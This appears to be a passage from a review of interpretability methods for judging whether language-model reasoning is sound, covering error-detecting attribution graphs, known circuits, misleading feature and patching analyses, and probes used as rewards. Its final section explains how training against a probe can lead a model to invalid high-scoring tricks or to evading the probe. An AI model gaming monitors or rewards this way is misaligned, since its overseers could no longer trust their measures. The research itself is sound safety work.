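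**Graph statistics.** The team replaced every MLP layer with a transcoder that had 131,072 features, of which at most 128 could be active at once. They computed a graph at the last token of each step with an open-source library from Anthropic's fellows programme, and kept the parts that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output. They then calculated three groups of statistics:

- overall measures, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token
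- the activity and influence of the features, and how many were active in each layer
- the shape of the graph, such as how densely connected it was and the length of the shortest path from input to output

**Classifier and baselines.** The main classifier used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of the previous ones. The baselines included measures of the model's uncertainty, methods that track how hidden states change across layers, and linear and nonlinear probes. The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong steps:

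| Problems | Steps | Wrong steps | CRV | Best baseline | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

CRV beat every baseline on all three sets. It also kept its advantage when the team compared arithmetic problems with the same number of operators, so this measure of difficulty doesn't explain the result.

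The probes' weak results are poor evidence of what hidden states contain. Sun and colleagues' detectors, which worked well on sums in another model, used the hidden state at the equals sign, while the probes in this study used an average of the hidden states over a whole step. On two of the three datasets, the probes did best with the token embeddings, which no layer has yet processed. A probe at a better location might close much of the gap. The study also had no baseline that classified steps from their text, so the results don't show that the graphs add anything to what a reader could see.

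On arithmetic, the graph's shape contributed less than the features' activity and influence. Leaving out the shape statistics lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out activity and influence lowered it to 0.883. Logistic regression on the same statistics scored 0.895 on arithmetic and did slightly better than gradient boosting on the other two datasets.

Much of the signal was already present before the model wrote the step. With graphs computed at the end of the previous step, AUROC was 0.687 on Boolean problems, 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.703 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, computing the graphs after the model had written the step did not improve AUROC. The classifier may therefore be partly detecting situations in which a mistake is likely, such as a complicated remaining expression, rather than a flaw in the calculation itself.

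### Transfer between tasks

If CRV had found a general sign of faulty reasoning, a classifier trained on one kind of problem should work on another. It mostly did not:

| Training data | Boolean test | Arithmetic test | GSM8K test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.570 on GSM8K, although those word problems consist largely of arithmetic. Two of the other transfers were worse than chance. The Boolean and arithmetic classifiers each worked to some extent on the other's task, perhaps because both tasks involve simplifying bracketed expressions.

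Training on all three sets restored performance on arithmetic and GSM8K but only partly restored it on Boolean problems. These tests show that one classifier can learn several kinds of error when it has examples of each, but not that it could recognise errors in a new kind of problem.

### What a flag means in use

An AUROC of 0.759 can sound useful, but errors are so rare in the Boolean data that almost every alarm would be false. Suppose a developer sets the cut-off low enough to catch 95% of errors. At that setting, CRV also flags 79.17% of correct steps. Among 100,000 steps:

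- 200 contain an error, and CRV flags 190 of them.
- 99,800 are correct, and CRV flags about 79,000 of them.

Only about 1 flag in 400 is a real error. A step picked at random has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong, so a flag adds very little information. The same calculation for all three datasets gives:

| Problems | Error rate among all steps | Share of correct steps that CRV flags | Error rate among flagged steps |
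|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 1 in 500 | 79% | about 1 in 400 |
| Arithmetic | 1 in 83 | 37% | about 1 in 33 |
| GSM8K | 1 in 15 | 80% | about 1 in 13 |

The Boolean error rate in the dataset is probably too low. Llama gave a wrong final answer to about 3,900 of the 30,000 expressions with five or more operators, and nearly all of those traces should contain a wrong step. The dataset has only about 250 wrong steps, so the agreement rule seems to have removed most of the errors. If all 3,900 traces had remained, about 3% of steps would be wrong.

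This correction would not make the flags much more useful. CRV flags 95% of wrong steps and 79% of correct ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 0.95/0.79, or about 1.2, whatever the error rate. At an error rate of 3%, about 1 in 28 flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 1 in 33 steps overall. This estimate assumes that CRV would do equally well on the errors the team discarded, which may be harder to recognise.

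The 79% figure is uncertain because the test set, a fifth of the data, held only about 50 Boolean errors. The cut-off for catching 95% of them therefore depended on the two or three that were hardest to detect. When the team trained the transcoders further on chat data, AUROC stayed at 0.76 but the share of correct steps flagged fell to 67%.

A developer who tolerated more missed errors would get more reliable flags. Averaged over cut-offs, about 29% of the flagged arithmetic steps were real errors, compared with 1.2% of all steps. For Boolean problems the average was only about 1%. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a research instrument because building a graph for every step takes far more computation than running a probe.

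### Correcting an error with one feature

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to find features behind particular mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step. The graph for that step contained a highly active feature in the last layer, which the team associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to that point and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

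In a second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9). It reached 41, then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it calculate −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

These interventions show that single features can influence which operation the model writes next, but they are weaker evidence that CRV's statistics identify the cause of an error. The paper gives two successful cases but no success rate, and reports no comparison with changes to other features. A feature in the last layer also acts almost directly on the next word, so suppressing it may have stopped the model from writing "multiply" without correcting whatever made it misread the brackets. The researchers also knew the correct next step when they chose what to change. A developer could not switch off the same feature everywhere, because most expressions require multiplication at some point.

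### What counts as a correct circuit

CRV learns from labelled errors and needs no description of correct reasoning. A stronger check would compare the model's circuit with a procedure known to be sound. The best-understood example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, fully worked out how small transformers learn modular addition. The network represents each number as an angle and adds numbers by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, the position of 2.

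The network has no direct way to add angles, but it can represent them by their sines and cosines and combine those with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

It then compares the result with every possible answer c. In idealised form, with p numbers on the circle, the score for c is

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Every term equals 1 when c is the correct answer. The sum runs over several frequencies k because one is not enough to separate close answers. With 113 numbers and k = 1, neighbouring answers are only 3.2° apart, so the next-best answer scores 0.998. Higher frequencies move neighbouring answers further apart. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the computation at chosen frequencies. The identities hold for every pair of numbers, so the computation is sound for the whole class of problems, as long as the network's approximation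 is accurate enough.

A sound procedure can coexist with an unsound one. Early in training, these networks memorise the examples, and the general procedure forms gradually alongside the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), these answers act as noise that hampers the general procedure until training removes them. A circuit analysis before then could correctly identify a sound procedure in a network that still gives wrong answers on new sums.

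Other networks solve the same task differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues (2023) named the rotation method the "clock", found an alternative they called the "pizza", and showed that one network can run several methods in parallel. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same kind of frequency-based method in a recurrent network and confirmed, by intervening on the weights, that those frequencies mattered for accuracy.

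*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a proposal to extend the clock to a wider family of tasks. It held that networks use one general method both for modular addition and for combining permutations, which are reorderings of a list. The proposal did not hold up, because later researchers examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different kind of circuit. The 2025 paper argues instead that one abstract algorithm underlies the various circuits for modular addition. If so, whether two networks use the same procedure depends on how detailed the description of the procedure is.

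Ordinary language models do not seem to use a single algorithm for addition. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku relies on many partial rules, such as "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum is around 50", and that almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had similarly described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Around the same time as the Haiku study, Kantamneni and Tegmark instead found that language models represent numbers partly by periodic patterns, as the clock method would require. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely describe the same computation in different terms, although features such as "starts with 95" don't fit the periodic description.

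Shortcuts and multi-step reasoning can also contribute to the same answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku went from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. But the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which could produce the answer without going through Texas.

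A checker that accepted only circuits resembling a textbook algorithm would thus reject some sound computations. A better checker would test whether the circuit's parts together give the correct answer across the stated class of problems, and identify which parts the circuit relies on when they disagree. Researchers can examine every feature on all 10,000 possible sums in two-digit addition, but nobody can list all the cases for a mathematical proof or a medical diagnosis, and there may be no agreed procedure to compare against.

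### Models that reason without writing

Circuit analysis matters more when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. Latent chain-of-thought models pass vectors from one step to the next instead of writing words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied CODI, a method that trains a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its steps. The paper's main model was a three-layer transformer with six latent steps.

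The task has known intermediate values. It starts with s_1 = x_1 and then applies

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50).

For the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the intermediate value is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. The answer is 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which becomes 39 after subtracting 50.

On problems of this length, the model did calculate the intermediate value, and Liang and Pan could read it at all six latent steps. They then changed the second input and used patching to restore hidden states from the original run. Restoring the state just before the latent steps brought accuracy back to 100%, restoring the first latent step brought it to about 80%, and restoring any step after the second had no effect. Information about the third input instead went almost directly to the position where the model gives its answer.

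The model also formed both intermediate values with one more input. On longer problems, with up to 31 updates, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. Giving the model up to 20 latent steps or up to seven layers did not reliably produce a fuller sequence of intermediate values.

The arithmetic of the task helps explain this. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most information about the earlier value is lost. Once the product of the most recent inputs is a multiple of 50, earlier inputs cannot affect the answer. A model can therefore solve many long problems exactly while ignoring the early inputs, but this fails when those inputs still matter.

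With a prime modulus such as 41, multiplying by a non-zero number never loses information, so every input continues to matter. The model's accuracy fell sharply with this kind of modulus, and the late intermediate values were no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a second task, where they directly controlled how many updates lost information. Both tasks are artificial and the models are tiny, but the experiments show how a model can appear to carry out a long calculation step by step when it needs only the final steps.

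### Soundness as a property of a whole model

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Soundness-Aware Level*, use internal features for a different purpose: to predict how well a model will reason after reinforcement learning. They start with a base model, which has not yet had that training, and compute its score in four stages:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder across eight of the model's layers and have a language model describe each feature.
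2. Look for features that tend to occur together, and treat them as if-then rules. For example, features for a square-root sign and the number 4 might predict a feature for the number 2.
3. Estimate the probability of each rule's conclusion when its premises are present, and have DeepSeek-R1 classify the rule as strict (a necessary truth), plausible or noise.
4. Plot how the probabilities are distributed within each class, and measure how far apart the three distributions are.

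The resulting soundness-aware level is 0 if the model gives strict rules and noise the same distribution of probabilities, and higher if the distributions differ between classes. The distributions for the three classes were clearly different in Qwen2.5 7B but looked similar in Llama 3.1 8B.

Across seven base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the score s predicted the error rate after reinforcement learning by the formula

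error = exp(−α · s^β),

where α and β are fitted constants. The formula explained 87% of the variation in error rates. This is a strong relationship but rests on few models, four of them from the Qwen2.5 family. Models with more mathematics in their training data might have both a higher score and better results, without one causing the other. The rules also record only which features occur together, so they may not correspond to steps the model actually computes, and the autoencoders left most of the variation in the hidden states unexplained.

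Even a reliable score of this kind would not show whether an individual argument is sound, because it averages over a very large number of rules to give one number for the whole model. A model with a high soundness-aware level can still strike out the 6s in a particular fraction, and doing so would not change its score.

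## How feature and circuit analyses have misled

Circuit analyses rest on the assumptions that researchers have named features correctly, that interventions disturb only their targets, that only one account of the computation fits the evidence, and that a substitute model works like the original. Each assumption has proved false in analyses that looked convincing. Some of these errors could make an unsound computation look sound, while others affect only the explanation of how a model reaches its answer.

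### Features that respond to the vocabulary of reasoning

Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing how active each sparse autoencoder feature is on reasoning traces and on ordinary text, then keeping those with the largest differences. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, so a feature that responds only to words such as "wait" would also qualify. Similarly, a linear probe can separate reasoning types by dataset format.

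In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features chosen in this way in six open models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from general text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning.

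In each combination, this raised the activity of 45 to 90 of the 100 features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, the paper's threshold for a small effect. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 features rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and kept the strongest result for each feature, so these counts are higher than a single test would give.

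The remaining features might have responded to something more abstract than particular words. To test this, the team gave Gemini 3 Pro up to ten rounds per feature to write ordinary text that strongly activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning traces that barely activated it. None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

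This test is hard to pass. Even an undisputed feature, such as one for French text, might fail after ten rounds of deliberate search. Running the same search on undisputed features would show how strongly a failure counts against a disputed one.

The team also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the features, each at twice its maximum activity, and measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

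| Test | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

Two of the three features cut GPQA accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, though the abstract calls the changes minimal. The model may often have failed to give a usable answer. Steering with random directions at the same strength would show whether these features had a special role or any change that large does similar damage.

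Sparse autoencoders may favour verbal cues because training penalises active features. Ma and colleagues model a hidden state during reasoning as a fixed cue direction plus a part that varies with the content and spreads over many other directions. If the autoencoder has one feature for each direction and the penalty has strength λ, the best sparse description shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. Suppose the cue and the varying part both have size 1, but the varying part is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks to 0.8 and most of the other coordinates fall to zero, so the autoencoder keeps 64% of the cue's squared length but only about 1% of the varying part's.

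The paper acknowledges that these results concern single features. A model may spread reasoning over many features or encode it nonlinearly, so a method that combines many features, such as Zhao and colleagues' step classifier, could still work. Even a feature that passed every test might not help in judging soundness, because the tests only require it to distinguish reasoning from other text. It could also respond to unsound reasoning, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s.

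### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Misleading labels were a problem before sparse autoencoders. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied single neurons in BERT by looking at the sentences that activated them most. As Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) recount in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the same neuron could seem to represent different things depending on which dataset the sentences came from. Checking a label on several datasets can expose this error.

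A stricter check is to apply the same method to an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. A language model described each feature based on texts that activated it. The team then highlighted tokens in other texts, and a language model used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the feature.

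In the largest model, the AUROC of these judgements was similar for the trained and random versions. It fell to near chance only in a control where the team replaced each input token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

A random network can have interpretable features because it passes on information about its input. If every "therefore" produces a similar hidden state, an autoencoder can find a feature for "therefore" even though the network has never learned to use the word. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoder may describe such a network correctly. But a clear label for a feature is not evidence that the network has learned to compute anything with it.

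However, only the trained networks' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend random networks as a routine control, together with measures of how abstract the features are. If a signal for sound reasoning is just as strong in a copy of the model with random weights, it can't reflect anything the model learned. Even a signal that disappears in the copy may still reflect question difficulty or a learned shortcut.

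### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that activation patching can change a model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use, so interventions can mislead even though they should provide stronger evidence than labels.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how. A network copies a number x to its output along a direct path. It also has a side layer with two hidden values, h₁ = x and h₂ = 0. The output ignores h₁ and adds twice h₂:

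output = x + 2h₂.

Since h₂ is always 0 in normal use, the side layer contributes nothing. Now suppose that a researcher takes hidden values from a run on 5 and patches them into a run on 1:

| Patch | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 |
| h₁ only | (5, 0) | 1 |
| h₂ only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both values | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Along the diagonal direction | (3, 2) | 5 |

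The diagonal direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching along it changes only the component of the hidden values in that direction, from 1/√2 to 5/√2. The hidden values therefore change by (4/√2)·v = (2, 2), and the new output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

The output is now what the network would give for an input of 5, as if the side layer carried the input to the output, but replacing the whole layer has no effect on the output. The diagonal combines two values. The first tracks the input but can't affect the output. The second can affect the output, but it stays constant in normal use, so the state (3, 2) never occurs there.

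Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model had to complete texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. It uses information about whether the repeated name, here John, came first or second. They searched for this information using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way.

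They measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. A 100% reduction means the two names have equal scores on average.

| What the team patched | Reduction in the gap | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
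| One direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect when the team removed the part that could not influence the output directly. In the small example, removing that part leaves only h₂, and patching h₂ does nothing. The direction in the hidden state kept most of its effect, which supports the view that the model uses it. MLP layers are especially prone to the problem because they discard many dimensions. GPT-2's MLP layers compress 3,072 values into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on later computation.

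In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended distributed alignment search, a method some of them had developed. They argued that hidden values naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a test that removes this variation could reject a genuine direction.

Their main example is the original version of the small network, where the direct path is a third value in the same layer. That value carries the input, but by their calculation the test leaves only 20% of its effect. The calculation uses a direction shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, and with that length the full effect remains. But the misleading diagonal also keeps its full effect, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial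 there, because rotating the layer's axes would swap the roles of the directions. In GPT-2 the two paths run through different parts of the model, so the distinction is less artificial.

Wu and colleagues also consider a patch that changes only 4.2% of predictions a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with this effect would together reliably change the prediction. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for other facts, and recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

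The dispute matters little for controlling a model's output but more for judging whether its reasoning is sound, because a researcher might use a patch to show that the model carries out a necessary intermediate step. If the patch works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, the model may never take that step without the patch.

### When the model reacts to the intervention

An intervention can also make a pathway look unused when the model normally relies on it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found this when GPT-OSS-20B added three-digit numbers in writing. To add 111 and 435, for example, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511 and then 511 + 30 = 541. The team changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641, which follows from the altered number, or 541.

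When a written step was altered, the model followed the alteration 39.3% of the time on average across five kinds of step. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it followed an altered sum about half the time. This suggests that the written steps often don't determine what comes next.

However, the result depended on how the team intervened. At the second addition, the model followed the altered number in 21.1% of cases. This rose to 73.3% when the team forced it to use attention patterns from unaltered runs on other problems, but was only 14.7% with patterns from other altered runs. The model seems to detect that something is wrong and take its information from elsewhere in the text. Patching the altered number into the middle layers also had more effect than changing it at the start, perhaps because the model could compensate less.

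Kang and colleagues conclude that testing a step can change the role it plays. But fixing the attention patterns is also an intervention, and it may switch off a check that the model always performs. In an unaltered run, that check would find no error. The evidence comes from a simple task, and most other steps showed the pattern less strongly.

These results weaken tests that alter a reasoning trace and treat an unchanged answer as evidence that the model did not need the trace. They are less worrying for judgements of soundness, since rejecting a false step is good reasoning. The team hand-labelled 60 traces in which the model continued freely after an alteration. The model openly corrected the error in 73% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%. Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't show how a model's attention patterns would change after such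 an alteration.

### Several accounts that pass the same tests

Even if every intervention works as intended, the results may fit more than one account of the computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

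In this network, 85 circuits each reproduced the output perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543. Such ambiguity can arise in a single neuron. If a neuron adds its two inputs, its value is 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. Counting values above 0.5 as "on" makes it an "or" gate, while counting only values above 1.5 makes it an "and" gate.

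Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not narrow the explanations to one. The team tested only two algorithms but found 159 ways to match them to parts of the network, all of which passed every intervention test. In similar networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four tasks. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

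These networks are far simpler than language models, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over to them. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. An explanation that predicts a model's behaviour and helps control it can be useful even if another would work equally well.

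A network can be judged sound even when more than one account of how it works fits the evidence. For example, "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so a network that handles all four correctly is sound on those inputs whichever account is right. Similarly, researchers disagree about which algorithm small networks use to combine permutations, but not about whether the answers are correct.

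The problem becomes serious when two accounts of what a model does agree on every tested case but differ on others in the class. For example, a researcher who tests a model only on fractions like 16/64 and 166/664 might be unable to tell whether it divides by a common factor or strikes out the 6s, because both methods give 1/4. Testing the model on 36/64 would distinguish them, because the correct answer is 9/16 and striking out the 6s gives 3/4.

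### Maps that do the computation themselves

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network and checks whether both give the same output. This requires a map between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's values. Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions, although the definition doesn't require this.

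Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that solves the task, because some map matches the two. The proof assumes that the hidden states preserve all information about the input, that every layer can produce every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

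A powerful enough map can match a network to an algorithm even if the network doesn't follow it. The hidden state identifies the whole input, so the map can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's intermediate values and choose a hidden state that makes the network give the required output.

The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but the team also tested randomly initialised Pythia models, which could not. The experiments used sentences with two names, like those in the GPT-2 experiments, and an algorithm that works out the order of the names before choosing one. With a nonlinear map, the untrained models matched the algorithm in 100% of test interventions. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their results roughly followed the model's performance during training.

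The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but did poorly on names that had not appeared in training. A held-out test set is therefore not enough if it repeats the training content. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps where there is good reason to think that the model represents the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers must balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, as they must with flexible probes, and nobody has a principled way to do so.

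This failure matters for judging soundness because an unrestricted map can make a network appear to use a sound algorithm when it doesn't. Measuring accuracy would catch this error in a random network, but not in a trained network whose shortcut gives the right answer on every tested case.

### What a substitute model can leave out

The substitute model behind an attribution graph matches the original model's output only because error terms make up for whatever the transcoders miss, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. If features contribute 6 points to the chosen token's score and error terms contribute 4, the graph doesn't explain where those 4 points came from, and the step that makes the reasoning unsound could be part of what the transcoders missed.

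A small error in reproducing a layer's outputs does not guarantee a faithful graph, because a transcoder is trained only to match those outputs on its training text. Suppose a layer reduces fractions by crossing out the 6s, and the text contains only fractions for which this works. A transcoder that divides by a common factor could match the layer perfectly on that text. The graph would then show a sound procedure even though the model uses an unsound one.

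Sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders, can reconstruct data well while missing most of the features that produced it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

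If transcoders have the same bias, they could easily miss the features that matter most for detecting unsound reasoning, since errors can be rare.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at or near random values. These scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard measures, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits. One of the three versions could still learn a considerable amount, because each feature direction could move until its cosine similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that allows a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature. Good scores on the standard measures therefore can't establish that an autoencoder's features are real, though training may still teach it something.

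The best defence of attribution graphs is that researchers can test them on the original model, as Ameisen and colleagues did with Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features. Reversing some of those features changed the last digit of the answer, which would be surprising if they existed only in the substitute model. Such a test supports the parts of the graph it tests, but it can't reveal a step the graph leaves out.

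Attribution graphs are better at showing that a model uses a shortcut than at ruling one out. If interventions confirm that a model worked backwards from a suggested answer, its written steps give that answer no independent support, even if the graph is incomplete. But a model whose graph shows only a sound path could still have used a shortcut that falls within the error terms, the part of the computation the graph doesn't explain.

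## Internal signals as a training reward

A probe that ranks attempts well can still make a poor training reward. Using a probe only to monitor a model doesn't change how the model behaves, but reinforcement learning makes highly scored attempts more common, including those the probe scored highly by mistake.

### From selection to training

Suppose an attempt's score u is its true quality q plus an error e. Quality and error are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean zero, with variances σq² and σe². Among attempts with score u, the expected quality is

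E[q | u] = u · σq²/(σq² + σe²).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. If quality and error have equal variance, an attempt with a score of 2 has an expected quality of 1. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the expected quality is only 0.5. Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so best-of-N selection helps even when the probe is weak.

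Training goes further because it changes which attempts the model makes. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about the best policy under such a penalty:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If quality and error really were independent and normal, this would raise average quality by σq²/β and average error by σe²/β, the same proportions as in the selection formula. The danger comes from rare attempts with unusually large errors.

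For example, suppose ordinary attempts have a quality of 1 and the probe gives them a score of 1. One attempt in 10,000 uses an invalid trick that has a quality of 0 but scores 3. If someone picks the highest-scoring of eight attempts, they would get the trick on about 0.08% of questions. Training to the optimum with β = 0.2 would multiply the odds of the trick by e^10, or about 22,000, and the model would use it in 69% of attempts. The average score would rise from 1 to 2.4, while average quality would fall from 1 to 0.3. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

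If the probe reads the model being trained, training can also change the hidden states from which the score is computed. The model can then learn to score well on the probe without gaining the property the probe is meant to detect.

### Rewarding factual corrections

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a reward to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. The team, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained Gemma 3 12B as follows:

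1. Gemma wrote long answers to factual questions on subjects such as biology, law and history.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out the checkable claims and used web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated.
3. The team trained two monitoring probes on Gemma's hidden states. One finds claims in the text, and the other predicts whether each claim is false.
4. When the second probe raised an alarm, Gemma had to decide in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and write a suitable response.
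5. Gemini graded examples of these responses. Two reward probes learned to imitate its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
6. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma supplied.

The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. Goodfire says this lets it scale up training without the model learning to evade the probes.

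The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, which the team divides into three parts:

- **10 points** came from the trained model making fewer false claims, even with no probes running.
- **35 points** came from inserting retractions and corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which reduced false claims in the rest of the answer.
- **13 points** came from the retractions and corrections themselves, after subtracting any new errors.

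The reward alone therefore accounts for only part of the 58% reduction. The full system also uses probes to monitor the model in use, and for each flagged claim it generates 32 responses and uses the reward probes to choose among them. The original Gemma, with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%.

The monitoring probes detected 56% of the false claims that the trained model still made when corrections were inserted, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. The model corrected 22% of the detected false claims and properly retracted 36%.

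Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to grade every response would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. When the probes were used to choose among 256 responses from the original Gemma, the success rate was also nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded its own responses in text. The team interprets this as a sign that Gemma's internal representations contain information the model can't express. However, the probes were trained on Gemini's grades and Gemma wasn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the hidden states add.

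The team checked for several unwanted ways the model could have earned the reward. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not become vaguer. Gemini rated its answers above the original model's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU fell by 2 points. Responses selected using the reward probes were equally good whether the probes read the trained model or the frozen copy, so 360 steps of training had not noticeably damaged the probes. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so both could have missed the same mistakes. The team checked some of Gemini's labels by hand.

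This reward encourages factual correction, not sound reasoning. A web search can often settle whether a claim is true, but it usually can't show whether a step in a new proof follows from the previous ones. Someone would have to label the arguments as sound or unsound. Language models often accept flawed solutions that reach the correct answer, so a probe trained on their labels might learn to detect correct answers instead of sound arguments.

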